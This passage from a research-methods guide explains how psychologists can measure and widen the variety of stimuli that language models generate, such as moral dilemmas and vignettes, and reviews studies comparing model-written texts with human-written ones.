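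Clustering is still useful for deciding which dilemmas to read together. Printing each group on its own page puts the most similar dilemmas side by side, so a person can judge what, if anything, they share. The number of groups is too arbitrary to report as a measure of variety.

### Content labels and the effective number

The most direct method is to decide which features of the content matter, label every item for each feature, and count how often each label occurs. For the dilemmas, these features might be the setting, the relationship between the people, who is at fault, and how the story implies it should end.

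A simple count of the different labels is misleading when some are rare, so researchers use the effective number. If a share $p_i$ of the items has label $i$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable the label of a random item is. If 24 of the 40 dilemmas take place in a hospital, 8 in an office, 4 in a school and 4 in a family, the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.230 + 0.230, or about 1.09. Its exponential, the effective number of settings, is about 3.0, so the set is only about as varied as one with three equally common settings, although four appear. If 37 dilemmas took place in a hospital and one in each of the other settings, the effective number would be 1.4.

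The effective number should be reported with the share of the most common label. A value of 3.0 could come from three settings with a third of the items each or, as here, from a set in which hospitals make up 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors about time show why both figures matter. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Rarer images included trains, candles and glaciers. The effective number was 6.2, which sounds fairly varied, but 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors, and most of the rarer images came from those. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, 85% chose the river and the effective number was 1.9. A researcher who plans to show participants one text at a time should count one main label per text.

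The tail shows that the models can produce other images, and in another experiment Schaeffer and colleagues tried to bring out more of them by rewording the prompt. Time was also an unusually narrow topic. The most common idea accounted for 68% of a sample of metaphors about time but only 23% of those about nature. A finding about one kind of prompt is therefore a poor guide to another, so researchers need to measure their own sets of stimuli.

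The effective number depends on how finely the researcher divides the labels. If the 24 hospital dilemmas are spread evenly over an emergency department, a ward and a pharmacy, counting these as separate settings raises the figure from 3.0 to 5.7. Distinguishing only workplaces from families lowers it to 1.4. No single division is correct, so to compare two sets fairly, the researcher must fix the labels in advance and apply them to both. The sets should also be the same size, because a larger one will contain more rare labels.

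Labels can measure variety only in the features that were labelled. The GPT-4 dilemmas described earlier, with 80 from each of 17 topics, have an effective number of exactly 17 for topic, but their mix of values was still biased. Settings are especially easy to vary without changing anything else, as the stories with fjords and olive trees showed, so it is sensible to label at least one feature of the plot or its moral as well as the setting.

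Two people can label 40 dilemmas by hand, but labelling 4,000 would require a model. It is safer to ask the model to name what each text contains than to rate how similar two texts are, because anyone can check a label against the text, whereas models tend to prefer text that resembles their own. Schaeffer and colleagues let a model add labels as it read but not rename or merge them. They merged duplicates afterwards, with a written reason for each. To check the labels, they had a separate run of a model label 100 metaphors from each of two collections without seeing the earlier labels. After they allowed for synonyms, the main labels matched for all 100 metaphors in one collection and 96 in the other. Two models can make the same mistake, though, so a person should also label a sample. In Jiang and colleagues' work, people agreed with GPT-4o's categories for chatbot prompts 74.7% of the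 time, which would be rather low for labels that the main result depends on.

### How much is known about the human baseline

Wenger and Kenett gave people and models the same three creativity tasks, a comparison the other studies lack. In the Alternative Uses Task, respondents listed unusual uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, they started from a given word and wrote up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* illustrates this with a chain from fire and candle through honey and bee to zebra. In the Divergent Association Task, respondents had to list ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible.

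They recruited 114 people online and removed 12 who had failed attention checks or finished suspiciously fast, leaving 102. They tested 22 models but used seven for the main comparison, one from each developer, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity. They combined each respondent's answers to a prompt into one text and measured the cosine distance between respondents' texts. In this table, a higher figure means more varied answers.

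| Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The gaps are large, between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations. The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, so worse performance on the tasks does not explain the gaps. The significance tests are less informative than the gaps because they treat every pair as a separate observation, even though seven models make only 21 pairs per prompt.

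Wenger and Kenett also examined whether answer format could explain the result. Their first prompt for the Alternative Uses Task included examples such as "fly a kite", and the models' answers were longer than people's. They reworded the prompt twice until the lengths roughly matched, which raised the distance between models from 0.427 to 0.459. When they compared only one-word answers, the distance rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, halving the gap from 0.28 to 0.14. This is a good reason to take format seriously, but it can't show that format caused half of the original gap, because restricting the comparison to one-word answers also changes which ideas are compared.

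Participants secretly using a chatbot are unlikely to explain the result, because this would have made the human answers more like the models' answers. Wenger and Kenett also analysed human answers collected in person before chatbots were common. These were somewhat more varied than the new human answers on the Alternative Uses Task and somewhat less varied on the other two tasks.

This work provides a human baseline for short verbal tasks that explicitly reward unusual answers, but not for Jiang and colleagues' prompts, and still less for vignettes. Wenger and Kenett considered using short stories but decided against it because they could not have separated similarity in structure from similarity in content. They also compared different models with each other, whereas a researcher who draws 40 dilemmas from a single model needs to know how much that model repeats itself. The journal version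 of the study is *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026). According to Dolan's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (2026), the two researchers caution that the results may not apply to non-verbal tasks or to models without the usual safety and conversational training.

### Collecting a human reference set and comparing with it

For now, researchers who want a human baseline for their own materials have to collect it. The human writers should get the same instructions as the model. If the prompt contains two example dilemmas, the writers should see both, because examples influence people too. A prompt with 600 words of formatting rules will need simplifying, and the model should then get the simpler version too.

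It is better to have forty people write one dilemma each than to have four people write ten each, because every author has their own writing habits. At the $15 an hour that Wenger and Kenett paid, 40 dilemmas that take 20 minutes each would cost about $200 before platform fees.

The harder problem is making sure that people write the texts themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers to three prompts and then left it out, because they suspected that language models had written most of it. Supervised sessions are the safest option. Blocking pasting and recording typing helps online, though a determined participant can still copy from another screen. Texts from before 2022 avoid the problem if suitable ones exist, but public texts may have been in the models' training data, which could make the models' output look more human.

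Length and format need to match before any comparison. A word range in the instructions achieves most of this, and the researcher can then remove headings, lists and bold type from both sets. Wordiness is harder to remove. Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, raise the possibility that automated scores of originality and variability reflect the style of models' answers more than their ideas. They scored answers from seven models as written, then again after rewording them to be less verbose while keeping the core ideas. Rewording a sample of the dilemmas in this way would show how much a similarity score depends on style. The reworded versions are only for measurement, and the main comparison should use the texts that participants will read.

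The researcher can then compare the two sets on two kinds of measure. One should use embeddings, preferably by matching sentences, and the other should use content labels. Whoever assigns the labels should not know which texts came from the model. Suppose people set 10 of their 40 dilemmas in offices, 8 in shops, 6 in hospitals, 5 in schools, 4 in warehouses, 3 in restaurants, 2 on building sites and 2 in families. The effective number of settings is 6.9, compared with 3.0 for the model, and the most common setting accounts for 25% of the set instead of 60%.

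To judge whether such a difference could be due to chance, the researcher can pool the 80 dilemmas, split them at random into two sets of 40, recalculate the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the random sets rarely differ as much as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling whole dilemmas avoids treating 780 overlapping pairs as 780 independent observations. If any person wrote more than one dilemma, the researcher must keep that person's dilemmas together in each split.

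A disagreement between the two kinds of measure usually suggests where to look. If the embeddings show a large gap and the labels show none, the model's texts may share a style or an unlabelled feature. If the labels show a gap and the embeddings don't, the labels are more trustworthy because a reader can check them.

A human reference set shows what people tend to write, which isn't necessarily what the stimulus population contains. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a model that keeps using it could be imitating human writers faithfully. Similarly, if most people set a workplace dilemma in an office and the model does too, that doesn't make offices representative of work. For features like the type of workplace, employment statistics would be a better standard than either the human or the model set.

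Whatever the scores, somebody should read the most common content directly, in this case all 24 hospital dilemmas in one sitting, and then the ten most similar pairs. They may notice that in 19 of the 24 dilemmas a junior nurse has caught a senior doctor in a mistake. This pattern could easily change how participants judge the nurse, and labelling the dilemmas "hospital" would not reveal it.

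## Why models repeat themselves, and how to get a wider set

If the measurements show that 40 dilemmas are too alike, the researcher can change the sampling settings, the prompt or the model. How well each change works depends on where the repetition comes from. Some of it comes from how the software draws tokens, but more seems to come from training, so the easiest changes tend to help least.

### Likely choices add up

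A dilemma involves many choices, and for each one the model picks some option most often. Suppose the most common setting, job for the main character, misdeed and ending each have a probability of 0.6. If the choices were independent, all four would occur together in $0.6^4$, or 13%, of the dilemmas, which is about five out of 40. A particular combination of four options with a probability of 0.1 each would occur on average once in 10,000 dilemmas.

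Each token a model generates affects the probabilities of the later ones. After the word "hospital", a nurse and a medication error both become more likely, so whole plots recur along with the details. Human authors have favourites too, but these differ from one author to the next, whereas repeated requests to one model all draw on the same distribution.

### What post-training adds

Post-training makes this distribution narrower, and one explanation is that people who rate answers like familiar ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They tested it on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. From it they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more helpful answer was also the one to which a base model gave a higher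 probability. They fitted the model

$$R = Q + \alpha \ln p_{\text{base}} + \text{noise}$$

where $R$ is an answer's rating, $Q$ is its real quality and $p_{\text{base}}$ is its probability under the base model. The weight on typicality, $\alpha$, came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

Post-training usually also penalises departures from the base model, with a strength $\beta$. Among answers of equal quality, training that fully succeeded would give each one the new probability

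$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{base}}^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. A $\gamma$ of 2 has the same effect as halving the temperature in the earlier example, which raised the probability of the office from 0.6 to 0.78, but here the change is in the model itself.

Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because much of the narrowing happens before any training on preferences. Zhang and colleagues followed one 70-billion-parameter model through its training and measured how varied its poems were. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after it had learned to imitate example answers, then by a smaller amount, to 10.8%, after preference training.

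The choice of example answers seems to matter a lot. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a small model whose developers publish its training data, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* One version, Think, learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, and lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that stage, averaged over 15 tasks. Another version, Instruct, started from the narrowed Think model and learned from a broader mix of sources, which brought its diversity back up to 38% below the base model's. Preference training then reduced Instruct's diversity by another 23 points and Think's by only 4, so the two ended up almost equally narrow. A third group of models skipped both imitation and preference training and learned only by reinforcement, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and code. They kept 93% of the base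 model's diversity, so post-training does not have to narrow a model this much.

The Olmo case also shows one way models from different developers become alike, which is by training on other models' output. Think's two teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the sources for Instruct included three OpenAI models. Developers also train on overlapping internet text. Most commercial models' training data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each route contributes.

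### Simulated populations before and after alignment

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) is the comparison psychologists are most likely to know. It tested five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters each. One model in each pair had been aligned, here meaning trained on preferences, and the other had not. In four pairs, the preferences came from another AI model rather than people. The models stood in for participants and did not generate stimuli, but the comparison does separate the effects of preference training from those of most earlier training.

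In the first task, each simulated participant named the colour most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and did so twice per word. Murthy and colleagues compared the distance between one participant's two answers with the distance between different participants' answers. The diversity score is the difference between these two distances, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. A score of zero means the simulated participants varied no more than one person answering repeatedly. People scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower. Alignment lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, a statistically clear effect but much smaller than the gap between models and people.

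In the second task, people and models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering model then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. For people, this was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models scored much lower and did not show the extra disagreement about politicians. Alignment lowered the probability by about 0.08 on average, although the pair based on Google's Gemma was an exception in some conditions. The researchers excluded some models for giving too many invalid answers.

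The direction of the alignment effect probably carries over to stimulus generation, since it agrees with the results on poems and on Olmo. The effect sizes don't carry over, because the models were small, the answers were single colours or choices, and the colour score measures whether simulated people differ from each other. A model whose answers varied widely but in the same way for every simulated person would score zero, yet it could supply a varied set of vignettes.

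### Temperature and min-p sampling

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy, but it affects every token, so a researcher who wants less predictable workplace settings in the stimuli also gets less predictable grammar and logic. A high temperature also brings back some of the bad answers that training had made rare.

The measured benefits of raising the temperature are small. In the colour task, Murthy and colleagues found that temperatures of up to 2.0 raised diversity, but changing the text before the question had a coefficient about three times as large. In the similarity task, temperature slightly reduced diversity. Thennal and Hatzel found that neither a higher temperature nor an instruction to avoid similar stories made stories much more varied. On poems, Zhang and colleagues got a better balance of variety and quality by combining temperature with a different prompt. It is therefore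 reasonable to leave the temperature at 1, or slightly higher if the text stays coherent, and to use other methods to get most of the variety.

Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely token, "office", has a probability of 0.6, the cut-off is 0.06, so min-p keeps "warehouse" at 0.1 and discards "lighthouse" at 0.01. Discarding tokens cannot widen a distribution by itself, but it is meant to make a high temperature usable by removing the nonsense.

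Jiang and colleagues tried min-p and found that 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. They concluded that preserving diversity would need more general solutions during training. Schaeffer and colleagues reject this inference, arguing that one sampling method's failure is not evidence about other changes to sampling or prompts, and that Jiang and colleagues had no evidence that changing training would work better. There is also reason to doubt that min-p increases diversity at all. An earlier reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, found that the original min-p paper had left out a third of the scores from its human evaluation and relied on flawed statistical tests. With all the scores included, min-p had no advantage in quality, diversity or the balance between them. Min-p's developers interpreted a second evaluation as support, but the reanalysis found no advantage there either.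 Researchers therefore have little reason to expect min-p to help, but its failure does not justify giving up on other remedies.

### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues then varied the prompt, starting from "Write a metaphor about" a topic and choosing five rewordings in advance. One added the word "creative", one asked for something original and memorable without clichés, and one asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. Another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The last told it to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. They ran every wording on the 15 models and 12 topics described earlier, which gave 54,000 responses.

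They measured the spread of the embeddings in three ways, each within single models, between models and across all models together. With 12 topics, this gave 108 comparisons between each rewording and the original prompt. Every rewording produced more spread than the original in at least 79.6% of these comparisons, and the best rewording did so in 91.7%. The poet prompt had the largest effect. It raised the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary, from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models together. Differences between the models' averages grew much less, and on one measure not at all. Longer responses do not explain the gains, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

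Responses can become more spread out without containing more ideas, so the researchers had a language model label each response with its main idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses the labeller could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of unclassifiable responses roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes any count of ideas less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that the rewordings preserved quality.

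Rewording the prompt thus seems to make the most common answer less frequent more reliably than it adds alternatives. Asking for startling, original dilemmas will also produce startling ones, while most ordinary disputes at work are not startling. The set may therefore become more varied by becoming less representative of the situations a psychologist wants to study, a problem that hardly matters for metaphors.

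### Asking for several items at once

A model that writes its items as a list can avoid repeating earlier ones. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of prompting and found that asking for all the answers in one request gave the most diverse set. The prompts included requests for jokes and short explanations, which fit into a list more easily than vignettes do.

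Verbalized sampling means asking the model for several candidates and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to each type of request. For "tell me a joke", that is one stock joke, but for a request for a distribution of jokes, they argue, it is something like the range of jokes in the text the model was first trained on. The model writes the probabilities as text rather than reading them from its calculations, but the method can work even if they are inaccurate. In their standard prompt, the researchers ask for five responses, and in a variant they ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

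In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary requests. Given an ordinary request for a story that began "Without a goodbye", a model produced three in which a woman called Elara had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a disc jockey who collapsed during a dance.

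Human raters saw smaller differences. They scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One per request | Plain list | Candidates with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes but made almost no difference for stories, which are closer to vignettes. The probabilities did help with stories, but only by about a third of a point.

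The method needs few resources, but quality falls if a model has to write too many candidates at once, especially with smaller models. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked for five candidates per request in most tasks. Asking for candidates with a probability below 0.10 has the same drawback as asking for startling dilemmas. Items from the same request are not independent draws, so the researcher should record which request each one came from.

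Another option is to generate far more items than the study needs and keep a varied subset. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) develops a way to choose such a subset, and notes that the subset's diversity is limited by what the pool covers. If none of 400 dilemmas takes place on a building site, none in the subset will either. Generating the pool accounts for most of the cost.

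### Writing the briefs first

The surest way to get a dilemma set in a particular place, such as a building site, is to name the place in the prompt. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, reports that when a model was given only a combination of categories, its scenarios were highly repetitive because it kept returning to the most typical example of each category. *The creative psychometric item generator* (2024) avoids this by giving the model a different list of words to build on each time.

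For workplace dilemmas, the researcher could list ten settings, such as a hospital ward, a warehouse, a school and a farm, and four relationships: two equals, a manager and a subordinate, a newcomer and an experienced colleague, and a worker and a customer. Pairing each setting with each relationship gives 40 briefs. The researcher then sends each brief as a separate request for one vignette, instead of requesting all 40 vignettes at once.

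Rotation can add a third feature without adding vignettes. Suppose the fault can lie with the first character, the second, both or neither. Combining these four options with every setting and relationship would take 160 briefs, but rotating them keeps the total at 40. The first setting gets the four options in order across its four relationships, the second setting starts from the second option, and so on. Each setting then occurs once with each kind of fault, and each relationship occurs two or three times with each kind. A finished brief might read: "Write a dilemma of about 100 words, set in a warehouse, between a newcomer and an old hand. The newcomer is at fault."

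The researcher should draw up the lists from employment statistics or interviews, because a model asked for ten workplaces will give the ten it produces most often. The researcher must also decide whether to use the same number of dilemmas for each workplace. If farms employ 2% of the workers in the stimulus population, four farm dilemmas out of 40 give farms too much weight in a simple average, though they are useful for checking whether farms differ. Some combinations, such as a customer in a warehouse, will be unnatural and need rewriting by hand.

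The effective number of settings is now exactly ten and that of relationships exactly four, but these figures only show that the model followed instructions. The following extracts are invented but typical of model-written fiction.

| Brief | Opening | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, newcomer and old hand | Marcus, a new picker in a busy warehouse, notices that Dave has been skipping safety checks. | Should he talk to Dave in private or go to their supervisor? |
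| Hospital ward, two equals | Priya, a nurse on a busy ward, notices that Elena has been altering charts. | Should she talk to Elena first or tell the ward manager? |
| Kitchen, manager and subordinate | Tom, a junior chef in a busy kitchen, notices that the head chef has been relabelling old fish. | Should he raise it with the chef or contact the owner? |

All three have a conscientious observer, a discovery in the first sentence and a choice between two ways of speaking up. None includes the option of keeping quiet or getting angry. The voice, structure and moral are also the same, and a participant who reads 20 of these will soon notice the repetition.

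Studies of real generated texts support the same conclusion. The stories for 236 countries differed in local details, such as fjords and olive trees, but shared a plot. Karouzos and colleagues found that, in responses to story prompts, the variety of wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.66 between its model-written scenarios from the same sector and 0.39 between those from different sectors. Part of this gap arose because the compared texts included the name of the sector, so the figures overstate the benefit of assigning sectors.

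The researcher can specify voice and structure in the brief, like any other feature. One dilemma can be written as an emailed complaint, another as a bystander's account, and some can begin after the decision. This works for every repeated pattern the researcher has noticed, but avoiding patterns nobody has noticed requires material from outside the model.

### Seeding with other people's material

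A seed is a piece of outside text that steers a single request. *SocialArena* drew its seeds from 10,000 books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Each request included ten keywords from one chapter as optional inspiration. Most books in Project Gutenberg are old enough to be out of copyright, so the keywords may well tilt the scenarios towards an older world. *SocialArena* argues that the keywords introduce no bias, because they are only a soft guide, a fixed template ensures coverage and people checked every scenario. But checking scenarios one at a time would not reveal a tilt across the whole set.

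Murthy and colleagues put different passages before their questions and found that unrelated or scrambled passages raised diversity more than descriptions of a person's race, job and home town. This is a reason not to rely on personas, though it hardly justifies putting scrambled text before a request for a vignette.

Real events are probably better seeds for workplace dilemmas. Employment tribunal decisions, advice columns and interviews contain conflicts that no one would think to put on a list. Each request should use a different event, because repeating one example in every prompt would make all the vignettes resemble it. The researcher also has to remove identifying details and check that the model has not rewritten the event to fit its usual plot, since it can easily turn a union representative's story about a stolen lunch into a lesson in open communication.

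### Using several models

An obvious way to try to recover the variety of 40 authors is to pool models. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, using a task in which people name as many words beginning with F as they can in one minute. They had recordings from 106 people, who gave about 17 words each. They told 34 models, in 45 configurations, each person's age, education and number of correct words, and asked each model to produce that person's list.

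The 106 people produced 476 different words in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most varied model that passed the researchers' checks, produced 226, and several newer models produced fewer than 100. The researchers then built mixed groups by picking one model's list at random for each person, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mixed groups averaged 179 different words, and the most varied one reached 214, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone.

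Mixing models repeated common words more often than it added rare ones because the models' vocabularies overlapped. For each pair of models, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun divided the number of shared words by the size of the smaller vocabulary. The result averaged 0.74 across all pairs and 0.90 among Anthropic's models. Mixing also replaced some of the best model's lists with narrower ones.

Naming words that begin with F is very different from writing a dilemma, but the gains on other tasks are similarly modest. Liu and colleagues scored sets of 50 answers by the total quality of the distinct answers, as a percentage of the best possible total. On prompts from real users, splitting the answers between the two best models raised the score from 23.8% for the best single model to 25.6%. On another set of prompts, it lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%. Choosing the best of 18 models for each prompt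 raised the scores to 33.0% and 59.6%, but this requires generating and scoring answers from all 18. A researcher with one kind of prompt can do this on a small scale by generating 20 dilemmas with each of several models before choosing which to use.

Using several models is still worthwhile, mainly because it shows whether an effect depends on the generator. It may also vary the voice, which crossed briefs do not change. Models from different developers, or of different ages, are a better choice than three versions from one company.

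### Models without post-training

If post-training causes most of the narrowing, a base model should produce more varied responses. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 responses from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished models. But a language model used as a judge picked the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Thennal and Hatzel left the base model out of their comparison because its stories were incoherent and did not keep to the word limit.

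Some of a base model's variety consists of errors, but post-training can remove good responses along with bad ones. On a task with checkable instructions, Karouzos and colleagues found that 83% of the loss of diversity remained when they counted only the responses that followed the instructions.

A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so researchers usually give it a document with several human-written dilemmas and let it write the next. They must then discard or edit most of the output, and heavy editing replaces the model's habits with the editor's. Researchers with the technical skills can take a middle way and put some of the base model's layers back into the finished model, as *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) does. On questions with many correct answers, this raised diversity while keeping most answers correct, and it worked together with verbalized sampling. Nobody seems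 to have tried restoring layers to generate vignettes. Both approaches need a model with public weights, which rules out the leading commercial ones.

For most studies, crossed briefs seeded with real events are the best place to start. They work with any model, and a reader can see exactly what the researcher varied. Verbalized sampling and a second or third model are easy to add. A base model is worth the extra work mainly when style is the problem and human writers are unavailable.

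### How much variety an experiment can take

Varying incidental features lets a result apply to more situations, but it also reduces control. The loss of precision is often smaller than researchers fear. In the earlier example with eight generators and five stimuli from each, if the wider set raises the variation in the effect between stimuli, $\sigma_S$, from 0.20 to 0.30, the standard error rises only from 0.074 to 0.082.

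A more serious danger is that the new details change what the manipulation means. For this reason, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used two kinds of scenario. One set came from 11 templates that made it possible to vary who was responsible for a bad outcome. The other reconstructed everyday conflicts, in which responsibility was less clear. The second kind is more realistic, but two people who judge such a conflict differently may have understood the facts differently.

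Tight control can also limit how far a result generalises. Fränken and colleagues had GPT-4 write versions of their moral dilemmas with mild and severe harms. In the main experiment they used only ten scenarios, all with mild harms and mild benefits, because severe harm can mask other effects. This was sensible, but their result concerns matters like the temporary closure of a park and might not hold when someone dies.

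The best compromise is to vary incidental features between vignettes and hold them constant between conditions. Each of the 40 briefs produces a matched pair in which the warehouse and the two workers stay the same and only the manipulated feature changes. The researcher, not the model, should choose a few fixed levels to compare for any feature that might interact with the manipulation, such as the severity of the harm.

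## Generating vignettes and other written materials

A researcher with 40 good briefs still has to decide whether to let a model write the vignettes. That depends partly on whether participants respond to a model's text as they would to a person's, and a few researchers have tested this by showing participants both. Their results are fairly reassuring about individual texts. There is much less experimental evidence about whole sets of texts, so most of what is known about recurring content comes from studies of fiction and of descriptions of imaginary people.

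### Dating profiles and trait sentences

In *Generating Experimental Text Stimuli for Psychological Research Using ChatGPT*, Lechuga and Karle had GPT-4 imitate materials from two earlier studies. In one test, 60 single students read four dating profiles and rated how close they expected to feel to each person. A researcher and GPT-4 had each written two of the profiles, one that disclosed a lot and one that disclosed little. Every profile answered the same six questions, including one about the person's worst memory.

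In the other test, 67 students read 48 sentences, each describing an act that implies a trait, such as laziness, without naming it. A human author and GPT-4 each wrote 24 of the sentences, one for each of the same 12 good and 12 bad traits. The students rated how good or bad each act was and how well the trait described it.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Human-written | Written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
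| Expected closeness, high-disclosure profile | 4.62 | 3.75 |
| Expected closeness, low-disclosure profile | 2.68 | 2.38 |
| Goodness of the 12 positive acts | 6.23 | 6.23 |
| Goodness of the 12 negative acts | 2.17 | 2.60 |
| Fit between all 24 acts and their traits | 6.16 | 6.04 |

More disclosure produced more closeness, whether the researcher or GPT-4 wrote the profiles. But GPT-4's high-disclosure profile produced 0.45 standard deviations less closeness than the researcher's. The effect of disclosure was therefore 1.94 points with the researcher's profiles and 1.37 with GPT-4's, although Lechuga and Karle report no test of whether these two effects differ.

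It is hard to draw a conclusion about models from this result, because each author contributed only one profile of each kind. The researcher's high-disclosure profile describes the phone call that brought news of a mother's death, and months of anxiety whenever the phone rang. A different memory from the same researcher might have scored below GPT-4's. The prompt also included the researcher's profile as an example and told GPT-4 not to repeat the answers in it, which ruled out the most affecting memory.

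The trait sentences are better evidence, since each average covers 12 of them. Average ratings of the positive acts were exactly equal, but participants judged GPT-4's negative acts to be milder, by 0.90 standard deviations. This looks like a value bias, because a general tendency to write bland sentences should have moved the positive acts towards the middle of the scale too. A model might acquire such a bias from post-training that rewards inoffensive text. GPT-4's sentence for "stupid" was also the only one of the 48 that did not clearly imply its trait.

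Another possible explanation is that both example sentences in the prompt were positive, one about helping an elderly woman with her groceries and the other about doing well in a neuroscience project. GPT-4 therefore had a guide to how good the good acts should be, but not to how bad the bad ones should be. An easy way to test this would be to add an example of a cruel act to the prompt.

A gap of 0.43 points over 12 traits also totals only about five points, so two or three odd sentences could account for most of it. The statistical test treated the sentences as fixed, so it doesn't allow for this. And with only one human author, the bad acts GPT-4 described may have been ordinary and the human's unusually harsh.

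If the bias is real, it would weaken any study that compares reactions to good and bad behaviour. The gap between the two was 4.06 points with the human's sentences and 3.63 with GPT-4's, about 11% smaller. A researcher who needs a description of a serious wrong should therefore specify how serious it must be, give the model an example of similar severity, and have human raters check that the output is serious enough.

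Lechuga and Karle also tested whether the two sources were equivalent, defined as a difference of less than 0.15 standard deviations. None of these tests showed equivalence, but the samples were far too small to establish it. Even at the usual 5% threshold, a study like this would need roughly 380 participants. The results on whether students could tell the sources apart were inconclusive for the same reason.

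### Natural-sounding sentences and the effects they should produce

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, often need many sentences with the same grammatical structure. Alzahrani (2025), in *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli*, found that people mostly judged AI-generated stimuli to be natural, but that the stimuli only partly reproduced known effects.

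Only one of the three experiments used model-written sentences. Ten native and ten second-language English speakers rated the acceptability of 16 sentences from an early version of ChatGPT and 16 from a published study. The odds of a higher rating were about 2.6 times as great for ChatGPT's sentences.

Another 31 second-language speakers read AI-generated sentences that appeared a few words at a time. People tend to read a phrase faster when the one before it has the same structure, so "a diligent student" should be quicker to read after "a kind teacher" than after "a teacher who is kind". Reading times averaged 982 milliseconds after a matching structure and 1,018 after a different one. The difference was in the expected direction, but its confidence interval ran from about 17% faster to 13% slower.

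This result is only weak evidence against ChatGPT's sentences. The original study found the effect only by comparing two kinds of priming, one of which Alzahrani left out for lack of money. All the participants in the original study spoke Chinese as a first language, whereas Alzahrani's had nine first languages. Alzahrani did not test the human-written sentences under the new conditions, so they might also have failed to produce the effect.

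In the other two experiments, AI voices read sentences aloud while participants looked at pictures. Listeners rated the English AI voice slightly above a human one (69 against 66 out of 100) and the Arabic AI voice well below a human one (69 against 81). Yet Alzahrani reproduced the expected effect only with the Arabic voice. The experiments also differed in their participants, software and timing, which may explain the different results. Even so, researchers should not assume that a stimulus works because people find it natural.

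### Clinical vignettes

In the most direct comparison of vignettes, Arnold et al. showed 66 people vignettes about social anxiety, depression or schizophrenia, some written by humans and some by a language model. The two kinds did not differ significantly in realism, clarity, engagement or emotional impact, and the estimated differences were all 0.10 or less. Participants were about as likely to think an AI had written the human vignettes as the model's. They were also about equally likely to think the intended diagnosis applied for both kinds (estimated difference −0.07, confidence interval −0.30 to 0.16).

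Clinicians had reviewed the model's vignettes beforehand, so the result applies to a model working with an expert. The diagnosis ratings are also an ambiguous sign of quality. A character with every textbook symptom of depression is easy to recognise, so 40 such characters would all get high ratings, even though many real patients are much less typical.

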